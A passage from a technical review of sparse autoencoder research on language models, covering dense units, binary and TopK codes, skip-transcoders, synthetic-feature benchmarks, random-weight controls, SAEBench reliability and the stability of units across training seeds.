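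Sun and colleagues also found that most dense units come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's values cannot be negative, so it needs two units to represent both ends of a line. A binary autoencoder could do this with one unit. If the hidden states lie at $+v$ or $-v$, a decoder bias of $-v$ and a dictionary vector of $2v$ reproduce both. When the two ends are equally common, the unit has an entropy of one bit, about as much as 12 units combined that are each on for 1% of tokens. The entropy penalty therefore discourages such a unit but doesn't rule it out.

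Many of the dense units had recognisable roles. Some tracked the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. In the final layer, 21 dense units raised or lowered the probability of next tokens beginning with a particular letter. Others lay in directions with little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing one of these directions changed how spread out the model's predictions were, mostly through the step that rescales the hidden state before the output.

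Any method based on short descriptions has particular trouble with one group of dense units. In one text, a pair of units in layer 12 followed the switch between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair followed the switch between healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's hidden state towards one unit or the other and had a language model judge which unit's examples the generated text resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from elsewhere. The units may track whatever the current topic is. If so, no fixed description would fit them, and ComSem would give them low scores. Sun and colleagues caution that a general property that is hard to describe could produce similar results.

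They could explain fewer than half of the dense units and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, as Cho and colleagues believe. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different units within it. So the subspace may be a stable property of the model even if the individual dense units are not.

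Anthropic examined the ten densest units of a transcoder with 30 million units and found plausible interpretations for six, many of them involving punctuation or grammar. The researchers were surprised that such dense units existed, because they had expected so large a dictionary to split them into narrower ones.

Some researchers have tried to split dense units into ones that activate less often by adding a penalty. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about one such penalty, objected that dense units might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary match the model's own features less closely.

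The same objection applies to the entropy penalty. Suppose a token's position in the text lies along one straight direction. A binary unit whose encoder row is aligned with that direction can switch only once as the text goes on. It might be on for every token after the 100th, which makes it dense in a long text. A unit that is on only between the 100th and the 150th token would be sparse, but a single linear projection onto that direction cannot produce it. An autoencoder without dense units would then lose most of the information about position. One could check this by training a probe to predict a token's position from the binary code and comparing its accuracy with that of a probe on the original hidden state.

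## Keeping the largest units and setting them to one, 2025

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose built a binary code with much less machinery than Cho and colleagues. Their encoder works like the TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues, except that it replaces the value of every unit it keeps with 1. If $T$ is the set of the $k$ units with the largest pre-activations, then

$$z_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \in T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i\in T} d_i$$

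Each reconstruction is the sum of a bias and $k$ unscaled dictionary vectors. Choosing $k$ fixes the sparsity, so the design needs no entropy penalty.

The jump to 1 has no useful slope, so training again uses the slope of the sigmoid instead. This is not quite suited to TopK, which keeps the units with the largest pre-activations, where the sigmoid is flattest. A unit far above the cutoff therefore changes little in response to a bad reconstruction.

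### Why drop the strengths?

Many SAE units make sense only when they are strongly active. Quirke and colleagues give the example of a unit for computer code in SmolLM2-135M, an open model with 135 million parameters. In the lower tenths of its activation range, the unit is also active in many contexts without code. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) had found more generally, in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, that written descriptions of units become less accurate at lower activation strengths.

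The group also worried that a code can hide information in how strongly its units are on. For example, two units with perpendicular vectors can rebuild every point in a quarter of a plane, but both are on for nearly all of those points, so knowing only which units are on does little to tell the points apart.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) presents a framework that uses SAEs to test hypotheses about collections of text. The framework leaves out activation strengths by default because they are not well understood, though the paper notes that they help in writing good descriptions.

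In a binary code, a weak activation must become either one or zero. If it becomes one, the unit adds its full vector to the reconstruction, which increases the error when that vector doesn't fit the input. Training therefore discourages units from turning on in doubtful cases, but a unit may still turn on for several unrelated things.

In the example with three directions 120 degrees apart, a binary code with the earlier threshold of 0.25 rebuilds the input exactly if at most two features are present, each at strength 1. There are seven such inputs (none, three single features and three pairs), and the ReLU encoder rebuilt the pairs at half their length. But the binary code doesn't record how strong a feature is. The input $2f_1$ has the readings (2, −1, −1) and gets the code (1, 0, 0), so the decoder returns $f_1$, which is only half of the input, and no other threshold would recover the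 rest.

TopK has no such threshold, so with $k = 2$ it must switch on two units even when the input is just $f_1$, and it adds $f_2$ or $f_3$ at full length. An encoder with strengths could give the unwanted unit a value close to zero. A binary encoder can only limit the error by learning units that do little harm when they are on, such as units with short vectors, or units that are on almost everywhere and act as part of the bias.

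### Transcoders with a linear bypass

Quirke and colleagues tested the binary rule in SAEs and in transcoders, which are built like SAEs but trained to predict a component's output from its input. The units of a transcoder trained on an MLP describe what the MLP computes, rather than only a vector inside the model, as an SAE's units do.

Most of the transcoders were skip-transcoders, an idea of Belrose's that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose had introduced earlier in 2025. A skip-transcoder adds a linear path that goes around the units:

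$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

The matrix $W_{skip}$ models the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the units only have to model the rest. With ordinary units, adding this matrix lowered the reconstruction error without making the units harder to interpret.

The skip path may matter more for binary units, because it carries feature strengths. For example, an MLP might respond to a feature of strength $a$ by adding $0.5a$ times one direction, and also add a second direction whenever $a$ exceeds 1. The skip path can reproduce the first response at every strength, and a single binary unit can reproduce the second. A binary skip-transcoder is therefore partly continuous, and a reader who studies only its units misses what passes through $W_{skip}$. An autoencoder cannot use the same path because its target is its own input, so $W_{skip}$ would become the identity matrix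 and leave nothing for the units to reconstruct.

The researchers also tried GroupMax, a variant of the selection rule that divides the units into $k$ groups of equal size and switches on the unit with the largest pre-activation in each. With $k = 2$ and pre-activations grouped as (2.1, 1.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, −0.4), TopK keeps 2.1 and 1.9, while GroupMax keeps 2.1 and 0.7. GroupMax doesn't require sorting across the whole dictionary, but two units in the same group can never be on together, even if both their features are present.

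Because each group makes one choice from a fixed list, the variant can use Gumbel-Softmax, a method that Jang, Gu and Poole published in 2017. During training, it adds random noise $g_i$ to each pre-activation $\pi_i$ before picking the winner, and takes the gradient from a smooth version of the choice:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{(\pi_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\pi_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how smooth the choice is. With the noise, each unit is selected with a probability proportional to $e^{\pi_i}$, so the units in the first group would be selected 51%, 42% and 8% of the time. Units with similar values of $\pi_i$ therefore all get selected some of the time. The smooth version also passes a gradient to the units that are not selected, since raising one unit's share lowers the others.

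The binary SAEs collapsed when trained with Adam, so a comparison between binary and continuous SAEs depends partly on how each was optimised. Some of the trained networks also had many dead units, which the group lists as a limitation.

### Results on SmolLM2

Most experiments used the MLPs in layers 0, 9, 18 and 27 of SmolLM2-135M, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 active units. The group trained every network on a sample of SmolLM2's training text.

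At the same $k$, the binary codes explained less of the variance and raised the next-token loss by more when their output replaced the original hidden states. This is expected, because a binary code with the same number of active units conveys less information. With 131,072 units, naming one takes 17 bits, so 32 active units need at most 544 bits. Adding a strength for each, rounded to 7 bits (the precision assumed earlier for GPT-2), brings the total to 768 bits, enough for a binary code with 45 active units. A comparison at equal description length would show how much of the deficit comes from the binary rule and how much from using fewer bits.

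Averaged over units, the binary codes had clearly higher fuzzing and detection scores. They also had more units that were active on over half of all tokens, and these scored poorly. Quirke and colleagues therefore computed a second average, in which each unit counts in proportion to the share of tokens $p_i$ on which it is active:

$$F_{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i F_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The two averages can differ greatly. For 99 units that are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have an F1 of 0.9, plus one unit that is active on 50% of tokens and has an F1 of 0.5, the plain average is

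$$\frac{99 \times 0.9 + 0.5}{100} \approx 0.90$$

and the weighted average is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{99\times 0.001 + 0.5} \approx 0.57$$

The plain average counts every unit in the dictionary equally, while the weighted average counts each unit in proportion to how often it activates in the text. The weighted average is closer to what a researcher sees when reading the code of a sentence. By that measure, the continuous codes for SmolLM2-135M scored slightly higher than the binary ones. Quirke and colleagues call their main result negative and advise against binary codes for most purposes.

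A single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B points the other way. It used skip-transcoders with 64 times as many units as input dimensions and 32 active units, and the group averaged the scores over four layers:

| F1 score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

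The binary code scores higher than the continuous code in every row, and weighting lowers the continuous code's fuzzing score more than the binary code's. If very frequent units were the general problem with binary codes, weighting should lower the binary code's score more. The run used only one random seed, so it isn't conclusive, but it casts doubt on whether the negative result holds for larger models. The continuous code's two detection scores are also oddly identical, and barely above the 0.667 that a scorer would get on a balanced test by always answering "active".

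The binary codes did best on sparse probing. After fine-tuning, the binary skip-transcoders scored higher than the continuous ones in tests with three random seeds per design. Before fine-tuning, they were ahead in three of four layers according to the results table, although the paper's text describes the comparison differently. Probes did worse without strengths when Kantamneni and colleagues binarised the units of finished SAEs, but those SAEs had never learned to work without strengths, whereas a binary transcoder has to make the on/off decision itself informative.

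A unit with high scores can still have faults. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary unit with perfect fuzzing and detection scores, which was active on "search", "searching", "looking" and "quest". They found that it was off on several other instances of these words in the same passages. The test did not reveal this because its inactive snippets were random, and few random snippets are about searching. Snippets chosen for their similarity to the active ones would make a harder test.

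To test whether low-scoring units matter to the model, the group sorted the units of a binary transcoder at layer 9 by fuzzing score, divided them into bins with about equal numbers of activations, and measured the next-token loss with each bin set to zero. Equal numbers of activations make the bins more comparable, but setting a very frequent unit to zero can exaggerate its importance. If a unit is on for 98% of tokens, its vector is practically part of the bias, and removing it shifts almost every output by the same amount. The loss might rise a lot even if the unit's occasional absence carried no information. Setting each unit to its average value instead would separate the effect of this constant shift from the effect of losing the unit's information.

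### Can polysemanticity be removed?

Quirke and colleagues eliminated weak activations as a source of mixed meanings, but in SmolLM2-135M they found mixed meanings again in the very frequent units. This leads them to suspect, though they say they cannot prove it, that no code can get rid of polysemanticity. If so, a network's activity could not be fully broken down into interpretable parts. They compare this idea with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the mind is not built from logical atoms.

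The first difficulty is that a unit can score low and still have a single meaning. One of the letter units that Sun and colleagues found is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 next tokens it affects most begin with R. This role is simple, but it would be hard to guess from only the text on which the unit is active.

Detection is also poorly suited to frequent units because it needs snippets in which the unit is never active. If a unit were active on half of all tokens at random, only about one in four billion 32-token snippets would lack it. Real activations come in runs, so such snippets do exist, but their text is unusual. Zhang and Wang (2026) make the related point in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that false positives become impossible to detect when a unit is active nearly all the time.

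The very frequent units may also result from this particular code. Some may be padding, since a fixed $k$ forces units on even when there is little to describe. Others may help record a feature's strength, which a single binary unit cannot do. If several binary units record the level of a feature that is present on every token, the one with the lowest threshold will be on for nearly every token. That unit would have a clear meaning, but few short descriptions could capture it. A binary version of BatchTopK would show whether padding is the cause.

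Zhang and Wang looked for a similar pattern in more than 600 continuous SAEs. They ranked units by dominance, the share of a token's total activation that a unit accounts for, averaged over tokens. In a binary TopK code, every active unit accounts for $1/k$ of the total, so dominance is frequency divided by $k$ and weighting by either is equivalent. In a continuous code the two differ, because a unit that is weakly active on half of all tokens has a high frequency but may have a low dominance. Frequency weighting gives that unit the same weight as a strongly active unit that is equally frequent.

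Zhang and Wang scored each unit by how often a language model, given the unit's description, correctly ranked three examples by how strongly they activated it. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. The most dominant quarter of units averaged 61.8%, and the rest 64.1%. The gap persisted among units of similar frequency. It was about five points for TopK, six for BatchTopK, and statistically insignificant for Gated and JumpReLU, possibly because those SAEs had more active units. So the most dominant units are harder to interpret in many continuous codes, not only in binary ones. But the size of the gap varies with the design, which would be unexpected if no design could remove it.

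A test on artificial data gives more direct evidence against the inference. Zhang and Wang trained 210 SAEs on data built from known, separate concepts, and the dominant units were again less likely to represent a single concept ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-12}$). Training an SAE can therefore produce mixed units by itself, so finding them in a language model does not show that the model's own features are mixed.

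There is also some evidence for separable features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a model builds each vector from a few features out of a large fixed set. It proves that, if the features occur in rich enough combinations, this set is the only efficient one. No other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active units, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many. The paper also proves that, with the right sparsity, a dictionary that is too small should still find the most common features, and that larger dictionaries should keep them.

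They tested this prediction on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the units in SAEs with 4,000 units had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 units. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their units, while at most 15% of principal components matched, and in most comparisons none did. This much agreement would be hard to explain if a network's activity had no natural parts.

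It does not prove that the parts exist, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They add that one could take the strength of their uniqueness theorem as a reason to doubt its assumption. The vectors also summarise whole texts and may be tidier than the hidden states of single tokens. The paper's definition of recovery is still relevant to binary codes. A feature counts as recovered if some threshold on a unit's strength separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. By that standard, one can ignore meaningless weak activations without training the whole code to be binary.

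Sparsity and binary values may also partly conflict. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that models with fewer nonzero weights have smaller circuits, but that, at the same total size, models with more nonzero weights are generally easier to binarise. A network with fewer connections may have to put more information into the strength of each signal. This finding concerns the language model's own weights, but the same could be true of an autoencoder's code when $k$ is small.

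The SmolLM2 experiments show only that one binary rule, trained in one way, moved the hard-to-read activity into frequent units. The stronger claim would need the same result under other rules, and the entropy-trained design of Cho and colleagues is the obvious one to test.

### Two binary designs, two sets of results

The two groups' results seem opposite. Quirke and colleagues report better average scores than continuous codes but too many frequent units, while Cho and colleagues report almost no frequent units but usually lower average scores than TopK.

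| | Quirke and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A unit is on if | it is among the $k$ largest | its pre-activation is at least zero |
| Units on per token | always $k$ | varies, held down by an entropy penalty |
| Language models | SmolLM2, 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion |
| Closest continuous baseline | the same network with strengths | a TopK SAE without the loss term for dead units |
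| Score | fuzzing and detection F1, plain and weighted | ComSem, unweighted |

The groups used different models and different parts of them, but their choice of metric probably matters more. The hoped-for benefit of removing weak activations is fewer false positives, which would raise F1 but leave ComSem unchanged, because only F1 counts them.

The two groups also count frequent units differently. Quirke and colleagues count a unit as active whenever it is 1, whereas Cho and colleagues rank units by burstiness, which leaves most frequent units out of the count. The entropy penalty may well have reduced the number of frequent units, but the published scores do not measure the reduction.

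The results do not directly contradict each other, because they reflect different filters. Both are compatible with a binary code that has many specific units and some very frequent ones. Training both designs on one model and scoring their raw zeros and ones with frequency-weighted F1 would show whether the entropy penalty helps.

Unlike the other group, Cho and colleagues tested steering. They encoded the final hidden state of 512 prompts with eight solved film-review examples and 512 prompts with none, averaged the codes in each set, and kept the 256 units whose averages differed most. Adding the decoded difference to the hidden states of prompts without examples improved accuracy more than the same procedure did with SAEs. The test used one dataset and one layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The averages are fractions, such as 0.7 for a unit that is on in 70% of the prompts, so the steering vector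 is a weighted sum that a single binary code could not express.

### Balanced bits and mixed codes

One response to units that are on too often is to penalise them directly. Smith and colleagues had already tried this with continuous SAEs and, according to Quirke and colleagues, did not find it especially promising. In November 2026, Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, used a penalty of this kind in a binary autoencoder for whole documents. Their code has $K$ bits, of which about $A$ should be on for any document, and the loss includes

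$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\bar{p}_i - \frac{A}{K}\Big)^2$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability, over a batch of documents, that bit $i$ is on. The penalty is lowest when every bit is on equally often. Another term pushes each document's probabilities towards 0 or 1, so that the bits make firm decisions. The authors call it an entropy term, but it concerns uncertainty about a single document, whereas the penalty of Cho and colleagues concerns how often a unit is on across a batch.

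With 16 bits and a target of six on per text, the penalty kept every bit on for between 33.7% and 39.6% of 127,600 short news texts, close to the target of 37.5% (six of 16). All 16 bits are dense by the usual standard for SAEs, and Iacus and Qi interpret them largely in combination.

The same penalty would be a poor fit for a large dictionary. With 131,072 units and 32 active per token, it would push every unit towards being on once in 4,096 tokens. A feature as common as Arabic script in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues (0.13% of tokens) would then have to be spread over about five units. Features of language differ greatly in frequency, and a penalty that evens out how often units are on would split the common features even if the model does not.

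Quirke and colleagues prefer a different remedy, a code in which some units are binary and others keep their activation strengths. A unit for a particular word could be binary, while a unit for position in the text could be continuous. They suggest letting the data determine the proportion of each kind and leave the design to future work.

The "more-bit decoding" of Cho and colleagues comes close to this, although it gives every unit the same precision. It combines $C$ binary units $b_0, \dots, b_{C-1}$ into one value before decoding:

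$$v = \frac{1}{2^C-1}\sum_{j=0}^{C-1} 2^j\, b_j$$

With two bits, $v$ can be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The entropy penalty still applies to the separate bits, while the descriptions refer to the combined value. At layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, with 8,192 combined units, the results were:

| Code | Reconstruction error | Active units | Units scoring above zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
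| 2 bits | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 bits | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
| 4 bits | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 2,029 | 0.376 |
| TopK SAE | 0.008 | 3,417 | 2,540 | 0.440 |

Most of the reduction in error comes from the second bit, possibly because of the encoder. Each bit can switch only once as a feature's strength rises, so four bits give at most five levels along one direction, not 16.

Cho and colleagues describe the more-bit codes as still superior to the SAE baseline, which is true for their ReLU SAE but only partly true for the TopK SAE. The three- and four-bit codes have lower reconstruction error than the TopK SAE, but they have fewer active units, fewer units with a score above zero and a lower average score.

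## Tests with known features and random controls, 2025 and 2026

An autoencoder can score well without having found the language model's own features. It might have picked up regularities in the text, or its dictionary might be so large that something in it always fits. To test for this, some researchers train autoencoders on artificial data built from known features and count how many of them the dictionary recovers. Others randomise part of the autoencoder, or the language model itself, and check whether the scores fall.

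### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial vectors with 100 dimensions. Each one is a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, and the features occur independently of each other. The group trained four kinds of autoencoder with settings matched to the data. The revised paper of November 2026 gives these results:

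| Feature frequencies | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Explained variance of those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.9% | almost none | about 0.67 |
| Unequal | 43% | 7% to 9% | about 0.71 |

An explained variance of 0.7 is weak evidence here that a dictionary has learned anything, because random directions might explain as much. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with it, so subtracting the vector's projection on that direction removes about 11% of its squared length. If every step of matching pursuit did as well, 20 steps would remove about 90%.

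The data also pack about 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Suppose 20 features are active, each with strength 1. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 or −0.1, so the active features together shift a reading by about 0.45 in either direction. Features that are present then have readings of about 1 ± 0.45, and absent features have readings of about 0 ± 0.45. Because nearly 3,200 features are absent, about 40 of them will have readings above 1 by chance. An encoder that kept the 20 largest readings would therefore choose mostly wrong units, even with the true dictionary.

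One plausible reason the activation function matters so much is that TopK's limit is almost exactly right for these data, since every vector contains about 20 features. The other designs apply one cutoff to many vectors. Suppose $k$ is 2, and a batch contains one vector with readings (4.0, 3.6, 2.4, 2.2) and another, half as long, with readings (2.0, 1.8, 1.2, 1.1). Each contains two features, which produce its first two readings. TopK keeps those two readings for both vectors. BatchTopK keeps the four largest in the batch, which all belong to the longer vector, so that vector gets two false units and the shorter one gets no units at all. A JumpReLU threshold low enough for the shorter vector would also let in the false readings of the longer one. Training on vectors of equal length would test this conjecture.

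TopK did not keep its lead on hidden states from a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Weakened versions of TopK came about as close to the trained version there as weakened versions of the other designs came to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues regard the lead as an artefact of the simplified data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made artificial data that are closer to language. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Most features belong to trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other, some other features tend to occur together, and frequencies differ widely. The space is also less crowded, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.35 for 3,200 random directions in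 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would be this crowded if it had a billion features.

The autoencoders had 4,096 units, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because a dictionary for a language model is probably also too small to hold every feature. No design recovered everything, but none failed as badly as in the test with 100 dimensions. The units of Matryoshka autoencoders reached an average F1 of about 0.88 as detectors of their best-matching features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal. Every feature in these data is a straight direction by construction, so the remaining errors must come from the autoencoders and their training.

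Korznikov and colleagues also ran this benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active units, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest dictionary vector was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka therefore came last, although it had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test on the same data. The two groups used different measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK. The details of training probably matter a great deal, so the figure of 7% to 9% should not be treated as a fixed property of the three designs.

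*SynthSAEBench* also shows that better reconstruction does not guarantee a better match to the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, most designs explained less of the variance. MP-SAE, which is based on matching pursuit, explained more of it but matched the true features less well. It reduced its error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

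### Frozen encoders and frozen dictionaries

For a real language model there is no list of features to check against. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared trained SAEs with versions that had little opportunity to learn features. They made three such controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary consists of random vectors that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each dictionary vector may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.
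- In the frozen encoder, each unit reads the hidden state along a random direction that never changes, and the dictionary learns.

They trained all versions on 500 million tokens. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active units on average:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
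| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal editing score comes from RAVEL. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French.

In their summary, the group reports that controls scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing, while trained SAEs scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. The controls' three scores do not all come from the same control, and no single control matches the trained SAE on all three measures. The 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, which does poorly at causal editing. The 0.73 is from the soft-frozen decoder, which does poorly at probing and is almost 13 points behind the trained SAE when probing uses five units.

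Chanin found that two scores for one-unit probing should differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is meaningful, so the gap of 0.03 here is too small to interpret. But across three layers and two designs, trained SAEs beat the controls significantly in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-unit probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds per version, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the other comparisons don't show that trained SAEs and controls perform equally well.

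RAVEL's causal editing score averages how often the targeted attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the first measure and succeed on the second. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. These scores are so close to that of doing nothing that the controls could hardly fall far behind.

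Both decoder controls can still learn, because they leave the encoder free to train. The encoder determines when units are active, and probing and description scores depend only on that. The cosine similarity floor of 0.8 also lets a decoder vector turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random vectors has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with any given feature. Turning that vector 37 degrees towards the feature would raise the similarity to about 0.67.

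Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature direction lying within reach of any vector is below $10^{-315}$. This calculation is correct for an exact match, but a unit can be useful without one. They also tried stricter floors. At 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, one-unit probing to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68. This floor lets a vector turn by only 18 degrees, but turning that far toward the nearest feature would still raise their similarity from 0.09 to about 0.4.

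The frozen encoder is the strictest control, because its activity patterns are random projections. Only about 30% of its units had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Its probing score is more worrying, because choosing the best of 73,728 random units gives an accuracy of 0.64. A trained SAE's 0.72 should therefore be compared with 0.64 rather than 0.5.

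The group's conclusion became milder over the year. In February, they wrote that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the ICML 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they reported the failure on artificial data for only three of four designs and concluded that the usual measures cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The November revision adds that the findings are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The milder conclusion fits the evidence better. If a partly random autoencoder scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score is a weak test, but the trained one may still have learned something the score does not measure.

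Random controls can also separate real effects from spurious ones. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies them to a small network that forecasts the volatility of share prices. The standard procedure found five groups of concepts that were stable across seeds. The researchers then changed each unit and compared the effect with that of changing randomly chosen units. Only one group had a clearly larger effect, 4.5 times that of the random units. Probes could read several of the other concepts from the code, but the network apparently made little use of them.

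### Language models with random weights

Another control leaves the autoencoder alone and removes what the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (The paper appeared at ICLR 2026; its original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.)

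The group trained TopK autoencoders on the ordinary models and on several randomised versions. One had Pythia's initial weights, from before training. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in a third they did the same but kept the trained token vectors. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

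A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions for 100 units from each autoencoder, and the group scored the descriptions by fuzzing. Trained and randomised models often had similar scores, especially the larger models, but the smallest models scored noticeably lower when randomised. Only the noise version scored close to chance throughout.

The noise version points to an explanation. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find units for single tokens, and these are very easy to describe. In symbols, if the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

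$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sum of the same features along different directions. The nonlinear parts of a network complicate this, but in a toy test a random MLP seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it. An SAE trained on a random model may thus give a perfectly accurate account of a network that does nothing interesting.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from randomised ones: the entropy of the distribution of a unit's activity over different tokens. A unit that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models it stayed low. Entropy is only a rough stand-in for abstractness, since the noise version had the highest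 values.

The group also cites work on chess, where the true features of a position are known. In that work, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. The group does not claim that SAEs find as much in random models as in trained ones.

### How reliable is SAEBench?

Many of these scores come from SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues built to replace the separate tests of individual papers. Besides reconstruction, probing, description scores and RAVEL, it includes tests of feature absorption and of unlearning, which means removing knowledge from the model. Two further tests set units to zero:

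- Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on texts in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the units for gender are set to zero.
- Targeted probe perturbation trains a classifier for each of several professions. It measures whether removing the units for one profession harms that classifier more than the others.

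Chanin checked these measures on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, and recommends that researchers stop using the two tests that set units to zero. At its usual setting, spurious correlation removal scored a perfect dictionary with a perfect code below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the dictionary matched the true features. When the tests removed 500 units, both scores fell as training went on.

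Sparse probing did better. For features that the SAE was large enough to represent, its rank correlation with dictionary quality was between 0.48 and 0.87. But with 16 units, almost every SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between dictionary vectors and true features was only 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore score almost perfectly on this test long before its dictionary matches the true features. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable of the measures.

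In tests on Gemma 2 2B, the benchmark distinguished broadly different designs but not small variations on one design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed a difference between versions that was clearly larger than chance, and four of the seven were measures of reconstruction. A researcher who compared single runs could easily pick a winner that owed its place to the seed. (Description scores and RAVEL need real text or a real model, so nobody can check them against artificial features in the same way.)

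### Different seeds, different units

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs whose training runs differed only in their random starting point. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 units shared only 30% of them. If an SAE finds features that exist in the model, two such runs should find mostly the same ones. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break down hidden states but does not give a complete list of the features that the model uses.

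In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which units fail to reappear across runs. They counted a unit as present in another run if some dictionary vector there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a unit reappeared in 75% of the other runs. Most units reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The average is much higher than 30%, more likely because of the smaller dictionary and the different model than because of the matching rule, since strict one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result.

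Removing the units that rarely returned harmed reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. This was true even though the group removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity (0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Descriptions of the units that rarely returned mentioned pieces of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable units.

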